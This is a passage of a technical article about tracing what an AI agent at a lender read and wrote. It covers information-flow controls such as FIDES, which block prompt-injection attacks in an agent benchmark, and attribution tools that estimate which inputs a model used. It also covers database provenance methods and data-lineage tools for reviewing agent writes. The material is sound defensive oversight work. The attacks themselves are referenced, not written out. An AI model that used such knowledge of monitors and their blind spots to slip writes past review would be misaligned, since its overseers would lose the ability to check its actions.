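| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows that the safe rule cut completed tasks from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four settings. FIDES recovered some of that loss, reaching 50%. The checks stopped every real attack in the benchmark, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES extended its lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 points to 16. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks.

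FIDES blocks a flagged write, but the lender would send it to a person, so the lost tasks would become reviews. Many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a lender might well want a person to look at those.

Hiding data can also make a decision worse while making its provenance look cleaner. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent never opened them, judged one payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password. The checks passed because no untrusted text had influenced the action, but the agent had ignored the field most likely to explain the payment.

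FIDES also doesn't fully control indirect influence, where data affects which tool calls the agent makes and not just the values in them. If the agent gets a yes-or-no answer about a hidden complaint, its later tool calls carry the complaint's label. But someone who can see which calls the agent made may still infer a little about the complaint. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean barring the agent from writing to public records after it has read confidential data.

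### Work out which inputs the model used

The remaining approach leaves the context unchanged and estimates afterwards which inputs affected the output. One method is to remove a document, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This fails when two documents contain the same fact. If the customer's income appears in both the transcript and an uploaded form, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, just as deleting one of BayTours' two boat tours didn't change the travel portal's list.

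Other methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. These measures include a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word it chose. When *p* is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the measured sensitivity almost vanishes even if a single document decided the answer. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that *p* was at least 0.99 for one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs.

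Sightline looks at attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier text as it produces each new word. For an input *S*, it adds up the weights *a* that the output at position *t* gives to every word *i* in *S*:

*m*ₜ(*S*) = Σ *a*ₜᵢ, for all *i* in *S*

Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect the output of a standard transformer only through attention. But models give some attention to everything, including text they don't use. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real links on average.

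In tests on model calls from 2,103 groups of open-source projects, with the threshold set to miss about 1% of real links, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the false links, depending on the model. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. Asking another language model to judge the inputs took about 13 seconds and 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for each one. At that rate, checking the lender's 40 documents would take almost nine minutes for a single write. Sightline needs access to a model's internals, but an open model can stand in for a closed one with about the same accuracy.

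The safe rule was also less wasteful in these programs than the 40-document example suggests, because only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 130 would be false links. Sightline would remove 57 to 85 of them and wrongly drop about 9 of the 870 real ones. A context full of search results probably contains more unused text than these prompts, where each input filled a slot that a developer had included for a purpose.

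For oversight, the real links that get dropped matter more than the false ones that remain. If each of the lender's 10,000 daily writes had two real sources, a 1% miss rate would lose about 200 real links a day with no alert. That rate holds only while new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, so the lender would have to recheck it after changing its prompts. It makes sense to keep the full list of inputs in the log, mark Sightline's shorter list as an inference, and use the shorter list to decide which writes a person sees first. A write near a credit limit shouldn't escape review only because an estimate removed its link.

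*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares a tracker called NeuroTaint with FIDES, and its results for NeuroTaint support the same conclusion. In 140 test cases where a source had no effect on the agent's later action, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint flagged one. NeuroTaint also caught 37 of 40 cases of indirect influence, while FIDES caught 17. But in 14 control cases with several sources on overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 and FIDES in nine. The lender's 14 call notes about one customer overlap in much the same way.

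Costa and colleagues describe earlier work by Siddiqui and others that picks out the inputs that seem to matter and generates the response again from those alone, which avoids estimating. If the lender's agent produces the income again with only the transcript in its context, the lender can use the second output and record the transcript as its one source with confidence, because the agent had no other document. This requires a second model call, which the lender could reserve for fields that lead to a consequential record.

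### What stays outside the log

A language model also draws on what it learned in training, which no log entry can identify as a source. If a customer says she has just started work as a nurse, the agent might fill in a typical nurse's salary that appears in none of its documents. The log would list the transcript as the source and could add at most the model version. Trackers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute information that came from training to a document. *Ghost in the Agent* includes six control cases for prior knowledge. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in one of them and FIDES in three.

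An agent that decides not to write leaves even less to trace. If it reads a letter about a customer's illness and doesn't add a hardship flag, no record changes. A log of reads would at least show that the agent opened the letter.

Complete lineage also doesn't make a value correct. Every edge in the lender's entry is right, and the income did come from the transcript of call 90417, but the agent added a zero and wrote 32,000 instead of 3,200. Software can catch some of these errors by searching the recorded sources for the written value, which in this case would not appear in any of them. The same search would raise a false alarm whenever the agent correctly divided an annual salary by twelve, so a failed search is a better reason to review a write than to reject it.

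## Trace a write forward inside a database

The agent's log ends at version 17 of customer 48213's row, which holds the wrong income. The lender's nightly job, a set of SQL database queries, then uses that row. With row-level provenance, the lender can see which credit limits depend on the write and, if it also keeps old versions of the row, how many dollars the write adds to each.

### Why, where and how

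Some of the lender's customers share an account, and the nightly job sets one limit per account. In a simplified version that ignores debts and repayment history, the job adds up the holders' monthly incomes, doubles the total and caps the limit at $20,000. The customer table contains the incomes, and a second table records who holds which account. The tracker gives every row a tag, such as *c*₁, so it can follow the row through the query.

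| Customer | Tag in customer table | Monthly income | Tag in holder table | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | *c*₁ | $32,000 | *h*₁ | A |
| 48214 | *c*₂ | $2,800 | *h*₂ | A |
| 51090 | *c*₃ | $11,000 | *h*₃ | B |

The job joins the two tables by pairing the rows that share a customer number. It then adds up the incomes for each account and gets $34,800 for account A and $11,000 for account B.

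Why-provenance covers the source rows that justify a result. Cheney and colleagues define a witness as a set of source rows that is enough to make a result appear. Account A appears in the output if at least one of its holders has an income, so it has two witnesses, {*c*₁, *h*₁} and {*c*₂, *h*₂}. Its lineage merges them into {*c*₁, *h*₁, *c*₂, *h*₂}, which no longer shows that either pair alone is enough.

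Where-provenance lists the cells that the query copied a value from. The account name in the output comes from the holder table, but the total of $34,800 has no where-provenance, because no cell contains it.

How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. In the provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues, account A's result is

*c*₁·*h*₁ + *c*₂·*h*₂

Multiplication means that the query used the rows together. Here, a customer row counts only when the join pairs it with a holder row. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) explains that the plus sign can mean two things. In a list of accounts, either product is enough to include account A, whereas in a sum, both products contribute to the amount.

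A polynomial also records how many times a row is used. One query on Cheney and colleagues' travel portal lists the cities where an agency offers tours, and counts the agency's home city as one of them. BayTours' result for San Francisco has the polynomial *t*₁² + *t*₁·*t*₃, where *t*₁ is the agency's row and *t*₃ is the row for a cable car tour. The square shows that one way of producing the result uses the agency's row twice. Why-provenance reduces the polynomial to the witnesses {*t*₁} and {*t*₁, *t*₃}, which aren't enough to reconstruct it.

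### Set the agent's row to zero

The polynomial for account A doesn't include the incomes, so it can't be used to recalculate the total. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extends the method to sums, counts and similar functions by attaching each amount to the rows behind it:

income of A = (*c*₁·*h*₁) ⊗ 32,000 + (*c*₂·*h*₂) ⊗ 2,800

income of B = (*c*₃·*h*₃) ⊗ 11,000

The symbol ⊗ means that an amount counts only if its rows are present. A tag is 1 if the row exists and 0 if it doesn't. With every tag at 1, account A's income is $34,800. If the lender sets *c*₁ to 0, the first term disappears and the income falls to $2,800. Account B's formula doesn't contain *c*₁, so its income can't change. For this query, a complete forward trace is the set of accounts whose formulas contain *c*₁, because no other account's result depends on the agent's row.

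The same approach works when the job filters on a total. Suppose the lender sends loan offers to accounts with a combined income above $5,000. The formula for account A's place on the mailing list then includes a comparison, which equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

[(*c*₁·*h*₁) ⊗ 32,000 + (*c*₂·*h*₂) ⊗ 2,800 > 5,000]

Setting *c*₁ to 0 leaves 2,800 > 5,000, which is false, so account A drops off the list. The opposite error is harder to catch. If the agent had typed $320, the total would have been $3,120, and the account would have dropped off the list along with any provenance attached to its row. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2025) describes software called DataProv that can keep such rows in its output, each with the comparison it failed. This option is valuable for oversight because a wrong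 refusal can harm a customer as much as a wrong approval.

Tags can also take values other than 0 and 1. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists several uses, such as finding the clearance level a person needs to see a result when some of the facts behind it are secret. The lender could similarly mark each row as reviewed or unreviewed and compute the status of every result. It would have to interpret the plus sign differently depending on the query, because one reviewed holder is enough to justify account A's place in a list of active accounts, but a single unreviewed income makes the account's total unreliable.

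Two queries that always return the same answer can have different provenance. Cheney and colleagues compare a query that returns a table unchanged with one that first joins the table to itself unnecessarily. A row *t* has the polynomial *t* under the first query and *t*² + *t*·*t*′ under the second, where *t*′ is another row that shares a value with *t*. Setting *t*′ to 0 leaves *t*², so the test for influence correctly shows that the result survives without *t*′. A test for reach would flag every write to *t*′, although no change to that row could remove the result. If a lender's tracker flags unrelated customers, joins of this kind in the nightly job may be the cause.

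The database can also rearrange a query to run it faster, which can turn *a*·*b*₁ + *a*·*b*₂ into *a*·(*b*₁ + *b*₂). Summers and Wu multiply out all brackets before they check anything, so the arrangement doesn't matter, but terms such as *t*·*t*′ remain. Keeping only the smallest witnesses removes those terms, and Cheney and colleagues report that equivalent queries always have the same smallest witnesses.

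### Updates need a row's history

The agent changed customer 48213's income from $2,900 in version 16 to $32,000 in version 17, so the lender needs to compare the new version with the old one. Setting *c*₁ to 0 doesn't make that comparison, because it shows what would happen if she had no row at all.

| Test | Income of A | Limit of A | Limit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as the agent left it | $34,800 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
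| Agent's row removed | $2,800 | $5,600 | $20,000 |
| Agent's write undone | $5,700 | $11,400 | $20,000 |

Removing the row makes the write appear to have added $14,400 to the limit, when it actually added $8,600. Both tests identify the right account, so removal is enough to trace which accounts the write reached. A lender that ranks writes by dollar effect also needs the old value.

Researchers include updates in the theory by treating each one as a query that reads the old version of a table and produces the new one. The agent's update becomes a query that outputs an income of 32,000 for customer 48213 and copies everything else. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) uses this view to control business processes. In its example, a user's status may change to "Verified" only if the previous version of the row had the status "Created".

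The history matters more when several updates form a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the agent's transaction contains three statements. The first sets the income to $32,000. The second puts every customer with an income above $10,000 in the "high" income band. The agent then notices its mistake and corrects the income to $3,200 in the third. The finished row has the right income but the wrong band. No saved version of the row contained $32,000, so nobody could explain the band by comparing versions 16 and 17.

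GProM, research software that adds provenance to PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQLite databases, handles this with a method called reenactment. It takes the transaction's statements from the database's log, turns each into an equivalent query and nests the queries in order. It then runs the nested query on the old row versions the transaction read, which reproduces the final rows with their provenance attached. In the example, the query for the band contains the query for the first statement, so the trace leads from "high" back to the $32,000.

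Reenactment happens afterwards, so it doesn't slow the agent's own writes. It does require storage, since the database has to keep a log of every statement and the old versions of every row. Many commercial databases can do both, but administrators often delete old versions after a few days. The lender would have to keep them for as long as it might want to trace a write, which matters most for damage discovered months later.

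### Where the theory has no single answer

Polynomials suit queries in which new source rows can only add results. Summers and Wu note that there is no universally accepted way to extend them to negation, recursion and window functions, which are common features of SQL.

A query that uses negation looks for the absence of something. Suppose the nightly job raises the limit of every account with no missed payments, and the agent records a missed payment against the wrong customer. Her account disappears from the list of raises, so there is no result to carry a polynomial and no path from the agent's row to the harm. One remedy adds a form of subtraction to the polynomials, and another gives the absence of a row its own tag. *PUG* (2018) presents a system that explains both why a result appears and why one is missing. According to Summers and Wu, earlier research found that no single treatment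 of subtraction is the most expressive, so the choice depends on the use.

Recursion lets a query apply its own result repeatedly, for example to follow a chain of people who guarantee one another's loans. If two customers guarantee each other, the query can go round the loop any number of times. Write *g* for the rows behind the first guarantee and *l* for those used in one trip around the loop. The provenance is then

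*g* + *g*·*l* + *g*·*l*² + *g*·*l*³ + …

*Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) explains that the most general provenance for such queries consists of infinite series like this one. For a forward trace, the lender can ignore the powers and record only that the result depends on *g* and *l*, a list that stays short however long the series is.

A window function calculates a value from nearby rows in some order, such as the average of a customer's last three monthly incomes. If a customer's incomes are $3,000, $3,100 and $3,200, and the agent enters $32,000 for the fourth month, the average of the last three becomes $12,767. Setting the new row's tag to 0 leaves an average of $3,150 over two months. Without the write, the first month would still be in the window and the average would be $3,100. The new row pushed the first month out of the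 window, and a formula built only from the rows inside the window doesn't include it.

A lender can avoid all of these gaps by running the job twice on copies of the data, once with the write and once without, and comparing the outputs. This needs no theory of provenance and gives the right answer for any job that always produces the same output from the same input, but it tests only one write at a time. To check quickly how far a write reaches, the tracker can use the safe rule for language models and count every row that enters the difficult part of the query as a source of everything that comes out.

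### A write that reaches a limit without changing it

The agent records a raise for customer 51090, the only holder of account B, from $11,000 to $11,500 a month. Doubling the monthly income gives $22,000 before the raise and $23,000 after it, but the credit limit is capped at $20,000 in both cases. Because *c*₃ is in the limit's formula, the write reaches the limit, but it has no influence on it.

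Reviewing this write tonight would change nothing, but the write's influence depends on the rest of the data and on the rules in force. If the lender raises its cap to $25,000 next month, the same stored income will determine whether the limit is $22,000 or $23,000. A wrong income that the cap makes harmless today could then raise a customer's limit months after the agent wrote it, on a night when no agent touched her row. A lender that lets such writes pass should keep a list of them and repeat the test whenever it changes the job.

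A write can also reach many values while barely changing them. Suppose the job adds 10% of the average income in the customer's district to each limit, and a district has 5,000 customers, each with a separate account. The extra $28,800 in one customer's recorded income raises the average by $5.76 and every limit in the district by about 58 cents. Row-level lineage correctly links that one write to 5,000 credit limits. If the lender escalated everything that reaches a limit, a person would have to review every income change in the district. Finer granularity wouldn't help, because the dependencies are real. The lender would need to measure the size of each change to distinguish one of 58 cents from one of $8,600.

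### Measure the influence of one write among several

The simplest measure is how much a result changes when the lender undoes one write. As with BayTours' two boat tours, this measure can show no change when two writes have the same effect. If the agent adds a zero to both incomes on account A, raising the second from $2,800 to $28,000, undoing either write alone leaves the total far above the cap, so the limit stays at $20,000. Undoing both lowers the limit to $11,400, so together the writes add $8,600.

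Alexandra Meliou and colleagues addressed this problem in 2010 by adapting a definition of cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In their approach, a row can be a cause even if removing it alone changes nothing, provided it becomes decisive after the removal of some other rows. Its responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other rows that have to go first. Applied to writes, each of the agent's two errors has a responsibility of 1/2, because the lender would have to undo one other write before this one made a difference. A write that matters by itself scores 1. The definition also lets an analyst decide in advance which rows can count as causes. The lender would choose the agent's recent writes and treat the rest of the database as fixed.

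Responsibility doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A write that alone raises a limit by $10 scores 1, the same as one that alone raises it by $10,000. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures effects in dollars. It is the average change in the limit when a write is added, taken over every order in which the writes could have happened. For account A, whichever error comes first adds $8,600 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of $4,300.

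Both measures divide the blame among the writes, so a lender that uses them to decide which writes a person should review could miss a large error. If ten wrong writes had each been enough to push the limit up to the cap, each would have a responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of $860. With a threshold of $1,000, all ten would pass without review, and the customer would still get $8,600 too much credit. These measures are more useful for sharing out responsibility afterwards than for deciding which writes to stop.

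It would be safer for the lender to test each write on its own and then undo all of the agent's writes to an account together. The combined test catches duplicated errors like the two extra zeros, while the individual tests catch errors that cancel out, such as $500 too much for one holder and $500 too little for the other, which would cause trouble as soon as someone corrected only one of them. This takes *n* + 1 tests for *n* writes. An exact Shapley value can require testing every combination of writes, which takes 2ⁿ tests, or 1,048,576 for 20 writes.

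### Run the tests quickly

*FaDE*, by Mohammed, Yao and colleagues, presents a system that can evaluate more than a million hypothetical changes a second on a standard benchmark. The system runs a query once and saves the query's lineage, then uses that lineage to recalculate results without repeating the joins and filters.

Earlier software did this slowly. ProvSQL, an extension for PostgreSQL, stores a formula for each result and works through it step by step. Mohammed and colleagues found that this was on average 15 times slower than rerunning the query from scratch. FaDE instead stores plain lists of numbers for each step of the query. For a join, the lists give the positions of the two source rows behind each joined row. For a sum, a list gives the group each joined row belongs to. To test a deletion, FaDE marks the deleted rows and passes the marks along the lists, which modern processors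 do quickly.

*Fast Hypothetical Updates Evaluation* (2025) presents FaDE, an extension for DuckDB, a database built for analysis. On a 1 GB database, one test of a hypothetical update took 6 milliseconds on average and 41 at most on one processor thread. Preparation took about 0.7 seconds, plus about a second if FaDE had to generate code for the query. FaDE reaches a million tests a second only when it runs many at once on several threads.

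FaDE can only delete rows or multiply their values by a factor. That is enough for the simplified job, since multiplying $32,000 by 0.090625 restores the old income of $2,900, and the lender can apply the cap to FaDE's output. It would not be enough if the job excluded customers who earn less than $3,000, because FaDE doesn't allow changes to values that decide which rows pass a filter, match in a join or belong to a group. Such a change could bring in rows that the original run never processed and that are missing from the saved lineage. Lending rules often include minimum incomes and income bands, so for many real jobs the lender would have to rerun the query.

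Detailed provenance for a large database can also take up a lot of space. Deutch, Moskovitch and Rinetzky (2020), in *Hypothetical Reasoning via Provenance Abstraction*, reduce it by merging tags into groups that the user chooses in advance, though this loses some accuracy. The lender could give each of the day's agent writes its own tag and put all the other rows, which it doesn't plan to change, under one shared tag. Merging customers by district instead would make it impossible to test a single write.

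### What row-level capture costs

Summers and Wu, citing earlier work, say that capturing provenance makes queries from 20% to 10,000 times slower. If the lender's nightly job takes 40 minutes, it would take 48 minutes at the bottom of that range and about nine months at the top. The slowdown depends mostly on how the database captures lineage and whether the query adds up many rows.

Perm and GProM rewrite the user's query so that it also returns the provenance. This works on an ordinary database without changes to its internal code. Sums are a problem because the rewritten query calculates the total and then joins it back to every row that contributed. Account A would appear twice, once next to each holder's row, and a total for a million customers would appear a million times.

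Smoke and SmokedDuck change the database engine itself. An engine already works out which rows match when it runs a join, so a modified engine can save the positions of those rows instead of calculating them again. Mohammed and colleagues report that SmokedDuck slowed queries on TPC-H, a benchmark of 22 business reports, by 10% on average and 33% at most. The lineage took up 8 MB for a 1 GB database. At those rates, the lender's job would take between 44 and 53 minutes, but the lender would have to move it to a modified version of DuckDB.

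Mohammed and Wu, in *Lineage Capture Trade-offs*, built three lineage-capture methods into the same engine to compare them fairly. Rewriting the whole query was portable but too slow. Saving the engine's internal variables was fastest but required the most invasive changes to its code. Rewriting each step separately fell between the other two in both speed and invasiveness. Mohammed and Wu suggest that combining the two faster methods may be the best compromise.

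Pintor and colleagues ran four systems on all 22 TPC-H queries in PostgreSQL, using 100 MB and 1 GB databases and a limit of ten minutes per query. The table shows their main results alongside the figures for SmokedDuck.

| System | Method | Result on TPC-H |
|---|---|---|
| Perm | Rewriting | Mostly near normal speed on simple queries; over ten minutes on several nested ones, even at 100 MB |
| GProM | Rewriting | Near normal speed on simple queries; can't handle nested ones |
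| ProvSQL | PostgreSQL extension | Ran only 6 of the 22 queries, and was the slowest system on those |
| DataProv | Rewriting | Near normal speed on simple queries; ran out of memory on some nested ones at 1 GB |
| SmokedDuck | Modified engine | 10% slower on average, 33% at most |

Nested queries, which contain other queries, are common in business reports. For one nested query, DataProv's polynomial exceeded PostgreSQL's 1 GB limit for a single piece of text, although the whole database was only 1 GB.

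Pintor and colleagues' results for simple queries look much better than those of Summers and Wu, who found that rewriting added between 2,000% and 75,000% to the time of two TPC-H queries, but the tests differed. Summers and Wu used DuckDB, a 10 GB database and a warm-up run before each measurement. Pintor and colleagues used smaller databases and emptied PostgreSQL's cache before every query, so reading from disk may have taken up much of the time and made the extra work look small. Summers and Wu's figures also include the time to check a rule against the provenance, as well as to capture it.

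In the same tests, SmokedDuck's approach added 300% to 700% overhead on two queries that combine many rows into a few totals, far more than the 10% average for capture. Saving the positions of the contributing rows adds little overhead, but a tracker that uses the contents of those rows has to join the saved positions back to the original tables. The lender should therefore plan for the overhead of using lineage as well as recording it. Summers and Wu's own proposal, Data Flow Control, avoids much of this overhead by checking a rule during the query without storing provenance.

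Another way to reduce overhead is to compute lineage only when someone asks for it. PredTrace, the system in *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024), saves some intermediate results and later turns a question about one output row into filters on the source tables. It adds little to the running time and can handle custom code as well as ordinary queries. Because it traces backward from a result, it would suit a reviewer who wants to know which source rows produced one credit limit better than a tracker that has to follow 200 writes forward before the job runs.

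TPC-H measures long reports that read a lot of data, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the lender's nightly job but not for an agent that makes 10,000 small updates a day. None of these figures include the overhead of keeping old row versions and statement logs for those updates.

For the simplified job, the lender may not need row-level capture. Once column-level lineage has narrowed the day's writes to the 200 that touch income or another field the job uses, the lender can calculate each affected account's limit with the old value and again with the new one. Each calculation reads only a few rows. For customer 48213, this gives the exact effect of the write, which raises account A's limit from $11,400 to $20,000 and changes no other limit. Row-level capture is worthwhile when a job mixes many customers' data, as with the district averages, because the lender can't tell in advance which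 accounts to recalculate. Without it, the lender would have to rerun the whole 40-minute job for each write it wanted to test.

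## Extend the trace across a whole organisation, and measure what it misses and costs

A wrong income rarely stays in one database. Suppose a connector copies the lender's customer table to a data warehouse every night. A SQL job there compares each customer's income with her debts, and a Python program uses the result to score how much she could repay. Every Friday, an analyst exports the scores and customers' contact details to a spreadsheet, which the debt-collection team uploads to the mailing system. Customers who are behind on payments get an offer of a repayment plan if their score is low and a final demand if it is high. Customer 48213 would get the final demand because of the agent's extra zero.

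The path from the customer table to that letter has five edges, and a different program or person creates each one. Row-level capture slows queries and stops at the boundary of the database that performs it. To follow a write further, organisations mostly settle for lineage between tables or columns, which they assemble from several kinds of evidence.

### Parse the code

A parser turns the text of a query into a tree of operations, and software can use the tree to work out which columns feed which. This method doesn't run the query, so it can find a path before any data moves along it. It also needs no permission to read customers' data.

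*LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents a free Python library that works this way. In the paper's example, an online shop wants to change the `page` column in its table of website visits. Three views (saved queries that other queries can use like tables) depend on that table. The view `webinfo` copies the visits from 2022. `webact` keeps only the rows that appear in both `webinfo` and the original table. `info` joins `webact` to customers and orders, and takes all of `webact`'s columns with the shorthand `w.*`.

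The shorthand is a problem because the query for `info` doesn't list those columns. LineageX sets `info` aside, uses `webinfo` to work out the columns of `webact`, and then returns to `info`. An older tool, SQLLineage, gave `webact` four columns that it doesn't have and left four real ones out of `info`.

LineageX also separates columns that supply a value from columns that a query only refers to, as in a filter or join. `webact` keeps a row only if all its columns match, so a change to `page` could remove the whole row. LineageX therefore reports that the shop's change could affect 12 columns. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question, it found the three columns that hold a copy of the page and missed the other nine.

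The same distinction affects how many writes the lender has to review. Suppose its SQL job skips customers who have no phone number. If the agent deletes a phone number, that customer loses her score, so the phone column affects the scores. But a tracker that treats every such reference as a path would also flag every corrected digit, and most of the agent's 10,000 daily writes could need human review again. If the graph records the two kinds of edge separately, the lender can review deleted phone numbers and let corrections through without review.

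Zhang, Miao and Wang describe LineageX as accurate but report no precision or recall, so the shop example is their main evidence.

A parser can only analyse the text it receives. A query may call a user-defined function (code that someone in the organisation wrote), and that function may look up a table that the query doesn't mention. Some programs build their queries as they run, so their source code doesn't contain the full text, and a Python program may contain no SQL.

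### Read query logs and make jobs report

Query logs capture query text that exists only while a program runs, because they record what the database executed. Meta logs the SQL that engines such as Presto and Spark run in its data warehouse, then parses it. Microsoft's OneProvenance extracts coarse-grained provenance from logs of database query events.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) also parses the queries an agent writes, by placing SQLGlot, the free parser that LineageX uses, between the agent and its database. The software lists every table and column in each query, so the agent can't leave one out. The paper tests this on only nine exchanges with a sample database, and warns of problems with views, stored procedures and renamed columns. When the lender's agent writes its own SQL, the parser would fill in the list of what the agent read.

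A log can't show a job that has never run, and it may contain only half of a data flow. When the analyst exports the scores to her laptop, the warehouse records the read but not the write. Meta has similar gaps where SQL does only part of the processing, and it joins reads to writes that carry the same job or trace ID. That method wouldn't work for the analyst's export because her laptop has no job ID to match.

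Programs that don't use SQL can report what they do. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a lineage system with four layers. In the collection layer, each program sends an event, usually in the OpenLineage format, when it starts, finishes or fails. Other layers store the events and let people search them. An enforcement layer then acts on the lineage graph, for example by copying a sensitivity label from a source to everything derived from it. At the lender, this layer would call a reviewer.

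An event from the Python program would link the job's output table to the scores, but it would list columns only if a programmer had added that detail. Otherwise the lender has to use the safe rule and treat every column the program read as a source of the scores.

Persuading every team to add this reporting takes a long time. Meta first relied on each system to send lineage to a central service, and progress was slow. It then wrote shared libraries in several programming languages that collect the lineage themselves, which made it much easier to add systems.

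### Match values at both ends

If neither code nor logs connect two systems, software can look for the same data in both. Meta does this in its web systems with a tool called Privacy Probes, which copies the inputs and outputs of a sample of requests and compares them. If someone enters "Atheist" on a dating profile and "Atheist" appears in a log, the tool records a high-confidence edge. It does the same if someone enters "Buddhist" and the word appears inside a longer record. But if a program turns a list of two religions into the number 2, nothing matches, and the tool can record only a low-confidence edge, based on both items appearing in the same request.

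Matching therefore works well when data is copied but badly when it is used in a calculation. It could find the connector that copies incomes to the warehouse, but it couldn't detect that a repayment score of 91 was calculated from $32,000. It can also produce false matches, since a monthly income of 3,200 may equal another customer's loan balance. Meta reduces that risk by comparing only data from the same request.

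Sampling can also miss rare events. A tracker that randomly sampled 1% of transfers would have about a 41% chance of catching a weekly export at least once in a year.

Meta's search tool follows the data until it reaches a low-confidence edge, then stops while a developer or an automatic rule decides whether the next item contains the data in question. If the answer is no, the tool drops that item and everything beyond it. This saves a lot of work, but wrongly excluding one item can hide a whole branch of the graph. Meta keeps a separate set of controls, Policy Zones, as a safeguard.

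The table shows the evidence that the lender is likely to have for each step on the way to the collection letter.

| Step | Likely evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Connector copies the customer table | Event from the connector, or matching values | Column links, if the event names only tables |
| SQL job compares income with debts | Parsed query | Logic inside user-defined functions |
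| Python program calculates a score | Event naming inputs and outputs | Which input columns affect the score |
| Analyst exports the scores | Log of the analyst's query | Where the file went |
| Team uploads the spreadsheet | Upload log of the mailing system | Which query the file came from |

The last two rows are halves of one flow. The lender could join them by checking whether the uploaded customer numbers and scores match what the analyst exported that day, as long as nobody changed the numbers in between.

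External services leave a similar gap. If the Python program sends incomes to a credit bureau and gets back a rating, the lender can log the request and the reply but can't inspect the bureau's calculation. The safe rule therefore applies there too.

### How many edges a parser misses

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, measured the accuracy of the SQLGlot parser while building a benchmark for AI agents that look for the causes of faulty data. To check the column edges that SQLGlot found in 13 projects, they changed one source column at a time, reran the project's real SQL and noted which output columns changed. At the lender, this would mean raising every income by 10%, rerunning the warehouse job and seeing what changed.

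The parser found 904 of the 958 edges that carried a value from one column to another, an edge recall of 0.944. It reported no false edges, so its precision, the share of reported edges that are real, was 1.000. All 54 missing edges came from queries that Kwok and colleagues label "simple", while the parser found every edge in the joins and totals. A lender that checked only its most complicated queries by hand might therefore miss these errors.

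Those figures exclude another 225 dependencies, in which a column used to join or group rows changed a total. The column edges omitted all of these by design. Suppose the agent moves customer 48214 from account A to account B. Each account's combined income changes, although no customer's income did. A graph of value edges links the credit limit to incomes but not to the account column, so this write would pass without review. If the lender counts these dependencies as misses, recall falls to 904 out of 1,183, or 76%.

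Table-level lineage does include these links. DataTrace found no errors in a separate check of 147 table-level edges. The lender could use table edges as a backstop for columns that jobs join or group by, though this would flag some harmless writes. It could also use a tool like LineageX, which records such columns. Both projects use SQLGlot, so the omission comes from DataTrace's design, not a limit of the parser.

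The experiment can reveal a dependency only if the test data triggers it. Suppose a job uses a customer's second income only when the first is blank. If no test row has a blank first income, changing the second doesn't change the output, and the experiment would not count it as an error if a parser also missed the link. Another 28 tests gave no clear result. The sample was also small, with only 13 projects. The team wrote three of them itself and built the other ten around real table designs.

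More importantly, Kwok and colleagues gave the parser all the SQL it needed. The 0.944 applies to only one of the five steps leading to the lender's letter, and does not cover the connector, the Python program or the spreadsheet.

### Language models for mixed code

Parsers struggle with pipelines that pass data between programming languages, and language models may do better. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 50 scripts used at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. People traced the origins of 1,700 output columns by hand, and 12 models then attempted the same task.

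The score for one column combines several marks:

score = *F* × *S* × (0.4*T* + 0.4*C* + 0.2*G*)

*F* is 1 if the answer has the required format, and *S* is 1 if the model names exactly the right source columns. Otherwise each is 0. The other marks run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's table names (*T*), transformation code (*C*) and grouping steps (*G*) match the human answer. If a column has 13 sources and the model names 12, the model scores zero.

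This strictness makes the score a useful lower limit on how often the model lists a column's sources perfectly, though the score doesn't measure edge recall. A column scores above zero only if its list of sources is exactly right, and no column can score more than 1. A mean score of 0.767 therefore means that the model listed the sources perfectly for at least 76.7% of columns, if every script counts equally.

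The table gives mean scores for five of the models. For the "explanation" columns, the prompt also included one example of an expert explaining, step by step, where a data column came from.

| Model | Instructions only, all scripts | Explanation, all scripts | Explanation, easy | Explanation, medium | Explanation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.418 | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
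| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.355 | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.016 | 0.648 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 0.014 | 0.304 | 0.377 | 0.302 | 0.154 |

Script difficulty affected scores much more without the explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.544 on easy scripts and 0.260 on hard ones, which draw on at least three data sources, chain several changes together and calculate totals. With three explanations, GPT-4o reached 0.881 on the hard scripts. Phi-4's near-zero score probably reflects trouble with the format rule as much as with the code, because one sample answer without an explanation raised the score to 0.511.

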